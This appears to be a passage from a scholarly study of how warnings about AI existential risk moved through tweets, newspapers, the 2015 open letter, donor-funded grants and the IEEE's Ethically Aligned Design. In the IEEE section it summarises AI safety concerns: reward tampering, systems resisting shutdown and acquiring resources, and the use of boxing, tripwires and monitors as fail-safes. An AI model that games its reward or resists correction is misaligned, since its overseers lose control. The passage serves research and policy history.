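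Musk's MIT remarks and Hawking's interview both fell in that quarter, so the timing fits well. But Bostrom's book was also new, and AI was improving quickly. A single turning point in a series of tweets isn't enough to separate the effects of these causes or to show what would have happened if Hawking had said nothing.

A larger gap is that the study does not trace how the message spread. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that this would take a network analysis, a map of who passed the message to whom, and left it for a further study. Without one, nobody can tell whether most people were responding to Musk directly, to newspapers or to one another. They also left open how media organisations framed the risk and why lay people amplified some risks more than others. These omissions considerably limit the study as a test of the framework. It supports the claim that prominent speakers came first,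 but offers much less evidence about how people changed the message as they passed it on.

Tweets are also a poor measure of fear. People who post about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and someone who shares a warning may think it ridiculous. Researchers at the University of Zurich later presented such scenarios to people directly. Respondents clearly distinguished abstract dangers from present ones and took the present ones particularly seriously.

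### What the press was saying the rest of the time

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured *New York Times* coverage of artificial intelligence from January 1986 to May 2016. They searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

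Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, so the alarming headlines of 2014 appeared amid mostly optimistic coverage, at least in this newspaper. But the share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz then trained a classifier on the newspaper paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar trend.

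The tripling is based on limited data. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

Fast and Horvitz found that the number of articles mentioning AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, five years before Hawking spoke to the BBC, so the celebrities of 2014 did not start the growth in coverage. Fast and Horvitz did not claim to know why it began, but they noted that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California. At that meeting, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the AI researchers' professional society, had discussed the long-term future of the field. Horvitz was one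 of the panel's chairs. The *New York Times* reported then that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The celebrities did not introduce that worry either, but they may have made extinction the best-known version of it.

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise only from around 2017. The search phrase probably explains much of the difference from the Twitter study. Musk said "existential threat" and Hawking said "the end of the human race", so an article quoting either of them would not match unless the journalist added the academic term. On this reading, the fear reached the public in 2014 and the researchers' name for it spread through the press some years later.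 Nerlich also found that the press used older symbols. When the Cambridge centre was set up in 2012, some British tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) compared tweets by 9,851 experts with about 200,000 tweets from February 2017 by 33,000 other people who used hashtags such as #ai. They found the experts by starting with 100 known specialists and working outwards through the accounts those people followed. They then used software to count positive and negative words in the tweets.

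| | Positive score | Negative score | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 0.82 | 0.248 | About 3 to 1 |
| Experts | 3.25 | 0.60 | About 5 to 1 |

Manikonda and Kambhampati reported that both groups were positive about AI but that experts were more negative, and they repeated this finding in the published version of 2018. The experts used more than twice as much negative language as the other group, but also about four times as much positive language, so their tweets were more positive on balance. The categories are also loose, because a user could qualify as an expert through words in a profile. Only 10 percent of the experts were identifiable as academics.

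The difference in subject matter is more reliable. General users tweeted most about the effects of automation on the future, including jobs (37 percent of their AI tweets), while experts tweeted most about how to build AI systems (25 percent). Existential risk dominated the risks people associated with AI, but most talk about AI was not about risk, and extinction was not the main topic for either group.

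### Who counted as an expert

Neri and Cozman credited the shift in perception to experts. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined much the same period and complained that experts were largely missing. The two accounts differ mainly in whom they count as an expert. Galanos argued that the people presenting AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018 were "expanding experts", whose eminence in one field led people to listen to them in another. Hawking was an expert on black holes and Musk on rockets, but Galanos considered their knowledge of AI questionable.

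Galanos listed famous people's statements in the press in chronological order and traced how they influenced government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. As a remedy, Galanos proposed bringing AI specialists into policymaking and studying the networks that linked the prestigious speakers with the new institutes for studying the future and its risks.

Officials may cite a famous warning to act on it, or to reassure readers that they have considered it and moved on. Galanos's later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests that governments may have adopted little of what the warnings said. Galanos observed that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field, with little or no connection to the old vision of replicating intelligence. Many of the 25 AI specialists in Britain interviewed for the thesis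 feared that hype would lead people to expect or dread more than researchers could deliver. But specialists were not neutral judges of the excitement around their field, since many admitted to exaggerating slightly themselves to win funding.

Some AI experts also took part in the public warnings. Russell co-wrote the article that opened the 2014 wave. In May 2015 Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, complained that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and pointed readers to a list of well-known AI researchers compiled by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had included only people with a strong record in the field who had also made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The list therefore proves that such researchers existed, but not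 how common they were.

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Nick Bostrom had relied on surveys of AI researchers, so Etzioni ran his own, asking when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who answered, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts were worried. He added that predictions of doom often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

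Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey had not asked about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. A person can believe that a catastrophe is decades away and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. An engineer can also study reactor meltdowns without overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

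Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question, which was about timing, could not show how dangerous respondents thought AI was. They cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. But that figure combines outcomes that are "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser's summary for the World Economic Forum lists the two separately. The researchers gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent and considered "on balance good" the most likely outcome, at 40 percent.

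Both camps could therefore quote the same researchers, since someone can expect a good result and still see an 8 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Muehlhauser doubted that the answers deserved much weight, because people who build AI systems are not trained in long-range forecasting. This is also a fair objection to Galanos, since a specialist in neural networks has no obvious advantage over a philosopher in judging how society will handle a technology that doesn't exist yet.

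Etzioni was right about the mood in the laboratories. The Week reported that most full-time AI researchers thought the fears premature, and that a common comparison was to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said that the singularity "rarely comes up". The argument over what researchers believe has continued since. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 researchers concluded that they were not concerned about it.

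Headlines made this disagreement look simpler than it was. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, observed that the two sides "have appeared in caricature" because they argued on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals. On 2 November 2016, in a response printed beneath Dafoe and Russell's article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed with them on many details, but he accepted that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said that a White House report on AI had somewhat eased his concern about this.

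## How people who held the concern came to sit on committees

In early January 2015, AI researchers met specialists from other fields at a private conference. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised it and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded both organisations. The conference produced a list of research priorities, and an open letter recommending them followed within days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the conference helped to launch all of the institute's work that year, including a grants programme and two more open letters.

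### A mild letter with alarming headlines

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January. Its signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The text, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. The closest it comes is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories recommended research in fields ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as intended).

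CRASSH's post has the same tone. Its examples include a self-driving car accident for which the law can't assign blame, and algorithms' role in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". It mentions human-level AI, but describes it as decades or possibly centuries away.

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark signed both this letter and the article of May 2014, which warned that AI might be humanity's last great event. Under the coding scheme for drafts, the letter's warning counts as reworded and much weaker than the article's. People who held the concern weakened the warning themselves, before any committee was involved, probably because a letter about extinction would have attracted far fewer AI researchers.

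The milder wording attracted many signatories. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories, including all three founders of Google's DeepMind and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too, as did Moshe Vardi, who edited the ACM's main magazine, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, the co-chairs of the AAAI's 2009 panel at Asilomar.

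The AAAI's magazine printed the text at the end of the year as a letter to the editor from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). According to an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, many of them Fellows of the society. The AAAI, a professional body, had thus published the concern in wording that few of its members could object to.

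Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence of what a person feared. Even Oren Etzioni signed it, a year before he denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat. His positions were consistent, because the letter contained no claim that superintelligence was a threat.

Journalists restored some of the concern that the organisers had left out of the letter. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* quoted the sentence about pitfalls, but its subheading referred to "artificial intelligence developing beyond human control". The magazine had some grounds for this wording, since the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which the article described as working to reduce existential risks. It also named Hawking among the signatories. Readers who knew who had organised the letter could guess at a worry that the text did not state.

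### Musk's donation and the grants

Four days after the letter appeared, CSER (2015) announced that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute would distribute the money, most of it for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Engadget's headline, listed on its page *Future of Life Institute*, was "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet". Skynet is the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

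Musk explained the gift by pointing to the signatories. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quoted him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." But Musk also advised CSER, had taken part in the January conference and had signed the letter himself. His warnings had helped create the attention that the letter drew on, and he could then cite the letter as a more respectable reason to act than his own fears.

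On 1 July the institute named 37 research teams that would share about $7 million, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects on both distant and present dangers. Seth Baum proposed to model the ways people might build superintelligence, using fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to trace how a failure could happen. Dietterich planned to study how a system could detect "unknown unknowns", situations its designers never anticipated, and turn to a human for help. Peter Asaro planned to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a research centre on AI strategy under Nick Bostrom.

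Tegmark told reporters that the real danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The press release also mentioned the new *Terminator* film, which opened that week. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* shows that his warning had little effect.

The second funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,186,000 and reviewed the results about a year and a half into the projects. It said the grant was mainly meant to grow the field of AI safety. The reviewers thought the programme had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety, and had increased the "perceived legitimacy and necessity" of the work. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or joined.

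The review also reports that an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for including wording similar to the institute's own in one of the foundation's calls for research proposals. Nobody at the foundation had to believe in an existential risk for this to happen, because the letter had made Russell an obvious person to ask.

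Some of the growth may have been superficial. Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway as AI safety. They also thought their money had probably made little difference to the programme's wider effects, because the programme would have gone ahead without it. These views come from Open Philanthropy's review of its own grant, which staff of the Future of Life Institute read before publication, so its doubts are more persuasive than its praise.

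Musk's money was still funding grants in 2018, when the institute awarded another ten, this time specifically for research on AGI (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

### Volunteers for the IEEE

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems in early 2016. Its executive director, John Havens, wrote about technology and wellbeing and had previously worked as an actor and then in public relations. In October 2015, he had published an article on creating a code of ethics for AI.

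*Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016), a blog post named after the initiative's first publication, describes how the initiative worked. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, joined because somebody asked him to, and became co-chair of the committee on general principles. The committees met mostly by phone, gathered once in The Hague at the end of August, and published a draft in December. Winfield credited the speed to Havens's energy. He also told readers that anyone who cared about the issues could get in touch to join a committee or propose a new one.

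Joining the initiative was much easier than joining a formal standards project. It belonged to Industry Connections, an IEEE Standards Association programme for developing ideas that may later become standards. The initiative's draft, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), carries notices that it is not an IEEE standard, position or policy statement. Committee members had not necessarily agreed on its contents. The draft did not go through a standards ballot, which limits how many voters can come from each category, and nothing prevented a committee from drawing all its members from one circle of acquaintances.

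One of the eight committees that wrote the draft dealt with the safety of AGI and superintelligence. It had six members, fewer than any of the others.

| Member | Post listed in the draft | Among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon (co-chair) | Chief operating officer, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No |
| Richard Mallah (co-chair) | Director of AI projects, Future of Life Institute; director of advanced analytics, Cambridge Semantics | Yes |
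| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science, Cornell University | Yes |
| Carrick Flynn | Research assistant, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | No |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor, University of Louisville | Yes |

The Future of Humanity Institute was Bostrom's research group. Christiano had also received one of the 2015 grants, for work on systems that act as a human overseer would want.

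Others from the same circle held other positions in the initiative. Mallah was on its executive committee and chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, whose members included Russell, Horvitz and two more grantees, Asaro and Heather Roff. Tallinn and Bourgon were on the committee on building human values into machines. Three Cambridge researchers with ties to CSER worked on the general principles. The draft thanks the Future of Life Institute for its research priorities, and CSER and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for their "seminal efforts". It also thanks a long list of governments and societies.

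When the draft appeared, readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong were surprised to find an engineering body citing Bostrom. In the discussion, *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide*, one commenter remarked that people underestimate how true it is that "90% of everything is showing up", and listed the six members. A participant from CSER added that he, his colleague Huw Price and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute had attended the workshop in The Hague that worked on and endorsed the section. He wrote, with a winking face, that he was confident the section "would have been terrible" without such people.

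That is a participant's opinion of his own side's work, and nobody can check what a different committee would have written. But the thread shows that more people helped with the section than the draft lists, and that the additional people he named came from the same few institutes. One commenter on the forum dismissed the draft as buzzwords hiding a desire "to regulate and control".

### Asilomar

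In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, the Californian site where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. It produced 23 principles for AI research, ethics and longer-term issues. The fifth is that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The last limits the purposes for which anyone should develop superintelligence. The institute had avoided that word in its 2015 letter, which brought many researchers to its side, but was now willing to be more explicit.

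In *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017), Havens discussed eight of the principles. He liked them, but he read them as someone who works for a standards body. He called superintelligence "a very tough term" and wanted it defined. He asked whose ideals counted as "widely shared" and suggested relying on established human rights, because people can look those up. On the principle about a culture of trust among researchers, he wanted a next step that would create one.

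Havens's sharpest comment was about the sixth principle, under which AI systems "should be safe and secure" for as long as they operate, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". He thought "verifiably" was the best word in the sentence, because two people who disagree about what is safe can still go through the same checklist. He said the last four words "kind of destroy the sentence", because anyone could use them as an excuse.

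The IEEE draft of the previous month has nearly the same sentence without the qualification: AI systems "must be verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". It comes from the committee on general principles, whose members included the three Cambridge researchers. The dates suggest that the Asilomar wording was adapted from the IEEE draft and weakened, with "must" changed to "should", though both groups may have drawn on an earlier text. Either way, the committee's wording was stronger than the campaigners'.

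### Missing expertise or a small network?

A defender of the AGI committee can argue that the IEEE needed specialists and got them. In 2014, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had singled out four non-profit institutes: CSER, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Two years later, three of them supplied members of the committee and people from the fourth helped at the workshop. If hardly anyone else was doing serious research on the problem, a committee on superintelligence had few other places to find members. Without these specialists, its section would have been written by people who had never worked on the subject, and Galanos objected to the celebrity warnings because they came from such people.

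The same overlap can make these people look like a closed group. Tallinn co-founded two of the institutes, financed the conference that led to the letter, and then joined an IEEE committee. Francesca Rossi signed the letter, won a grant, served on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board and sat on the initiative's executive committee. The AGI committee's notes cite several works by two of its members, Christiano and Yampolskiy. Specialists in a small field can hardly avoid citing themselves, but a reader seeing the IEEE's name on the cover might have taken the section for the opinion of a society with over 400,000 members.

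Committee places were free to anyone who asked, and there is no sign that anyone bought one. Donors influenced membership indirectly, by paying for people's time. An institute devoted to existential risk can employ someone to spend months on a document about superintelligence, while a professor who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no such employer and little reason to join the phone calls. Open membership therefore favoured people who already believed the subject was important, without anyone having to exclude the sceptics. The money did not create all of the work it paid for, however. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 2015 grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money, who might well have done similar work without the grants.

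Their influence was also uneven. The initiative's committee on personal data had 21 members, including employees of Cisco, IBM and Sony, and none listed an existential risk organisation as an employer. "Outsized" fairly describes the network's influence over one section of the draft, which had the smallest committee and the most speculative subject, but not its influence over the whole document.

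This also complicates the social amplification framework, because some of the people who issued the warning joined the committee, the framework's "amplification station", and altered the warning themselves. Comparing the warning with the committee's text can't separate their effect from the institution's.

### The slower work of standards

The IEEE draft took less than a year, so a few committed people could work on it from start to finish. Formal standards projects take much longer. Safety organisations can join them as liaisons or through national standards bodies, but they achieve very little by attending only once.

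Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was one of the CSER researchers on the IEEE's general principles committee. Years later, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as sean o h, he called standards work unsexy, tedious and slow. He wrote that large companies have people whose day job is to sit in bodies like ISO and look after the company's priorities, while AI safety has "a few people fitting it in alongside a million other priorities". He kept meeting the same exhausted academics and campaigners on the international working groups he served on.

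His explanation is plausible, though he was arguing for more funding and for people in his own position, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. An independent researcher needs years to become senior enough for an invitation, and funders find it easier to reward a striking publication than patient work on proposals between meetings. The new field of research that donors backed in 2015, with its own papers and workshops, was easier to get excited about than paying somebody to answer comments on the fourth draft of a standard.

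## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, from first draft to first edition

The IEEE initiative published version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, version 2 in December 2017 and the first edition in 2019. According to IEEE (2023), more than 700 volunteers worked on it, and the three versions drew over 500 pages of feedback. The chapter on AGI and superintelligence is an unusually well-documented case of how an engineering body handled a warning, because people who held the concern wrote the chapter, outsiders criticised it in public, and anyone can compare it with the final text and the standards that followed.

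Winfield compared version 1 to the Requests for Comments, the informal papers in which engineers worked out how the internet should operate, and told readers that nothing in it was "set in stone". Each committee listed issues, explained the background and offered "candidate recommendations". Havens (2017), in *Ethically Aligned Standards*, counted more than eighty issues. The AGI chapter contained four of them and took up seven of the eighty pages of committee text.

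### What the committee wrote in 2016

The committee opened the chapter in IEEE's first draft by writing that highly capable AI might transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and bring unprecedented prosperity. It added that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to achieve it.

The first of the four issues is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The committee traced such behaviour to mistakes in the objective function, which defines mathematically what a system is supposed to achieve. It cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

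The committee took three examples of failure from Amodei's paper. A system might gain control of its reward signal, as a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. It might fail in conditions unlike those in which it learned, or it might take a harmful action to learn its effects. The committee also took Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that sufficiently capable systems are likely to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their objective function discourages it.

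The committee asked every AI research team to pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Make systems transparent enough for their operators to understand how they reason.
3. Build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems, including ways of "boxing" a system so that it can't affect the outside world.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden jump in their own capability.
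5. Make systems "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, and help with this or at least do not resist.

The fifth goal comes from Soares and colleagues, who had shown how hard it is to design a safe off switch. The committee was therefore asking teams to ensure something nobody yet knew how to do.

The next issue is that safety is difficult to add late. The committee wrote that natural selection produced brains by trial and error, and that rebuilding a brain so that one could trust it with unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". It added that AI developed by brute force might be just as hard to correct. The committee described the result as technical debt, programmers' term for the extra work that early shortcuts create later.

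The committee argued that AI developers should consider safety before they settle on a method, and it used the C programming language as a cautionary example. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning, which saved memory and looked elegant. But this choice also made it easy to write programs that copy text past the end of the space reserved for it, a mistake that attackers still exploit decades later.

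*Ethically Aligned Design* recommended that systems be "safe by design", so that extra precautions would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators, restrained only by limits on what it can do, would not meet this standard. The document said developers should still use boxes, tripwires and monitors, but as "fail-safes rather than as a first line of defense".

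The other two issues are about people and institutions. The committee recommended that impartial review boards follow advanced projects from the start, with a special review if a system improved itself rapidly or failed to accept correction. It said researchers should choose designs that lead to good outcomes even if the research team is not especially virtuous. They should also share safety research openly, though the committee thought the case for openness was less clear for other research. Researchers should be able to report poor practice without retribution. The committee also encouraged developers to adopt Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should serve "all humanity" and widely shared ideals.

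### How an existential threat became an engineering problem

The chapter does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophe". Two years earlier, Musk had guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. The committee kept most of the reasoning behind that fear, including the badly chosen goal, the resistance to shutdown and the rapid self-improvement. It described how much good advanced AI might do, but not how bad the outcome might be if things went wrong. It came closest in remarking that small defects "could have a very large impact".

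Under the coding scheme for drafts, the committee reworded the warning and made its scale vaguer. But it made stronger demands than the signatories of the 2015 open letter, who had asked in general terms for more research. The committee told development teams what to build, what to test and whom to consult. In this respect the engineering language made the warning more forceful, because a team can act on advice about objective functions more easily than on a prediction of catastrophe.

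The change of language probably came from the institutes that had developed the argument, not from the IEEE. No ballot or verification rule applied to version 1, and the committee's members came mainly from those institutes. The institutes and their allies already wrote about objective functions and corrigibility in their technical papers. The committee drew on those papers but did not repeat the strongest language in the works it cited. One of those works, Yudkowsky's essay, first appeared in a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

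In the same document, the economics committee listed the media's misinterpretation of AI as a problem that confuses the public. A contributor who wanted the others to take superintelligence seriously therefore had good reason to avoid sensational language.

Artificial General Intelligence Inc. still complained in its public response that thinking of this kind increased fear and could slow the development of critical technology, and that nobody had established that AGI was close. The chapter doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, and its argument for starting early doesn't depend on a forecast. Muehlhauser had tried to correct the same misunderstanding in 2014, and removing the word "extinction" did not prevent it.

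### What changed in version 2

Version 1 drew more than 200 pages of comments. According to IEEE, the initiative had grown from 100 experts to over 250 by the time version 2 appeared, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. Version 2 covered more than 120 issues in thirteen sections, up from eight. The new sections were on classical ethics, well-being, affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion), policy and mixed reality. The AGI chapter was therefore a smaller part of the document.

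The committee changed the chapter's wording more than its argument. In 2016 it measured capability by the ability to "optimize more complex objective functions". The new heading, as given in Explore AI Ethics (2017), uses the ability to "perform with greater autonomy" across more domains, which is easier for a non-specialist to follow. The initiative also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) throughout the document.

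The passages quoted in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* show that the body of the chapter still covered badly specified objective functions. The committee added IBM's chess program Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo to illustrate the difference between systems that people can easily understand and those that they can't. It kept Bostrom's norm, but changed the audience for its advice about virtuous operators from AI research teams to "technologists". Under the coding scheme, most of these claims count as kept.

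### What the public said about the chapter

The IEEE collection reproduces about 70 submissions on version 2, unedited. Sixteen came from groups at the University of Virginia, so the collection doesn't represent what engineers in general thought, but it includes some careful criticism of the AGI chapter.

The most detailed criticism seems to have come from employees of the chipmaker Intel, judging by the order of the contents list. They did not dismiss the subject, but they questioned much of how the committee had handled it:

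- The committee blamed bad behaviour on incorrect or imprecise goals. Intel's group replied that even well-designed systems can behave unpredictably, and pointed to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a system.
- The committee wanted transparent reasoning. The group thought this hard to achieve with deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, and proposed "as transparent as possible". A strict rule might exclude popular algorithms.
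- The group wanted Deep Blue and AlphaGo removed because both combine several methods, so neither is a pure example of one type.
- It called Bostrom's norm "ultimately unhelpful", because almost any developer could appear to satisfy it. Americans could not even agree on whether recent tax cuts had done good or harm. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence was beneficial should have to publish measurable criteria.

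The last point is the strongest, because engineers can't test a design against "the benefit of all humanity" until somebody decides which benefits count, for whom and over what period. Havens had made much the same complaint about "widely shared" ideals at Asilomar. The proposed change on transparency is less persuasive, because "as transparent as possible" would let a developer choose an opaque method and then claim to have done everything that method allows. Havens had objected to the phrase "where applicable and feasible" for the same reason.

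The committee wanted good results not to depend on the operator's virtue. Cathy Cobey, a partner at the accounting firm EY, pointed out that this is hard to ensure when a developer hands over the code to an operator who then modifies it. She suggested that developers restrict use by contract, keep ownership of the code and monitor what operators do with it.

GoodAI, a company that works on general AI, wanted a stronger warning. In a public comment, its representatives Marek Havrda and Olga Afanasjeva proposed a new issue about an AI race, in which competitors neglect safety in order to be first. Their draft recommendation called for AGI developers to discuss ways to reduce risks, "including existential risks to humanity", a phrase the committee had avoided.

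Manfred Bürger, a retired head of nuclear reactor safety at a University of Stuttgart institute, thought the whole document relied too heavily on technical fixes. In Bürger's experience, safety depended on well-trained teams and on institutions that check one another throughout a system's life. Building ethics into a machine in advance could not replace these, particularly if the machine kept learning. This account of how people lose control is easier to write into a standard for management procedures than a theory about superintelligent goals is.

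The three submissions that dealt directly with the chapter asked for corrections, additional safeguards and a broader warning, and none asked the IEEE to remove the chapter.

### Three missing chapters

The first edition came out in 2019 without the AGI chapter. Tech Monitor reported that it ran to 294 pages and set out eight general principles. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees whose chapters it had been unable to include "for timing reasons". These committees covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (formerly mixed reality). The first edition kept the other ten sections of version 2 in some form and added an opening chapter on putting the principles into practice.

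The acknowledgements said the three chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and the IEEE had accepted them. No later edition seems to have restored them, and a 2023 IEEE paper described the project as three versions made between 2016 and 2019. The initiative also published other material under the same name, including an IEEE paper for businesses whose committee planned to cover review boards in future papers. It is harder to rule out that the AGI chapter, or a version of it, was published elsewhere.

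A plausible explanation is that the chapters were not ready in time. Volunteers were writing them around their other work, and the comments on version 2 had given the AGI committee plenty to fix. The chapter on extended reality was also missing, and a wish to avoid superintelligence would not explain that, since the two subjects have little to do with each other. The editors announced the omissions and described the committees' work as ongoing. They still listed Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of the AGI committee, and Mallah still sat on the initiative's executive committee.

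But disagreement may also have contributed to the missed deadline. The three missing chapters had not completed their review, which could have run late because volunteers were busy or because reviewers disliked the subjects. Two of the chapters, on weapons and superintelligence, were probably the most contentious in the document.

The stated reason, timing, should stand unless records contradict it. They might show, for example, that the AGI committee delivered a finished chapter before the deadline, that the editors gave other committees more time, that reviewers considered the subject too speculative, or that IEEE lawyers objected to its appearing under the society's name. The chapter's apparent absence in later years is weaker evidence against the stated reason, because volunteers often move on once a project's main publication is out.

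Whatever the cause, the final text omitted the chapter and with it the whole argument. The omission weakened the committee's message but did not withdraw Version 2, which had already circulated widely and which anyone with a saved copy could still cite.

### From four principles to eight

In version 1, the general principles covered human rights, responsibility, transparency and awareness of misuse. The second version added well-being. The first edition has eight:

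- human rights
- well-being
- data agency, meaning people's control over information about themselves
- effectiveness
- transparency
- accountability
- awareness of misuse
- competence

The general principles committee did not include a principle about loss of control or superintelligence in any of its three sets. The 2019 first edition dropped the separate chapter that had covered the subject.

The nearest substitute in the IEEE first edition is the seventh principle, under which creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of their systems in operation. This could include both a superintelligence that resists shutdown and a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. No inspector could confirm that a company had guarded against every potential risk. The introduction lists warnings about privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, economic harm and the security of critical infrastructure,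 ending with "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", which could refer to anything from increased loneliness among teenagers to the end of civilisation.

In version 2, the law committee recommended that governments and industry identify the decisions and operations they should never delegate to machines. Intel's group asked it to delete "and operations", which the group considered too broad. The first edition's summary still includes both "decisions" and "operations", and also calls for rules that ensure "effective human control", so the initiative did not remove everything a large company disliked. However, the passage is about what people should choose to delegate, and does not cover a machine that takes control for itself.

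### Which concerns became standards

The initiative's second aim was to supply ideas for formal IEEE standards, and IEEE had already approved three standards projects when version 1 appeared. P7000 would describe a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, P7001 would cover transparency, and P7002 would cover data privacy. (The "P" marks a project that is not yet a standard.) The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) mentions discussions about six standards besides P7000, including P7001 and P7002. The series soon included projects on algorithmic bias, fail-safe design and well-being.

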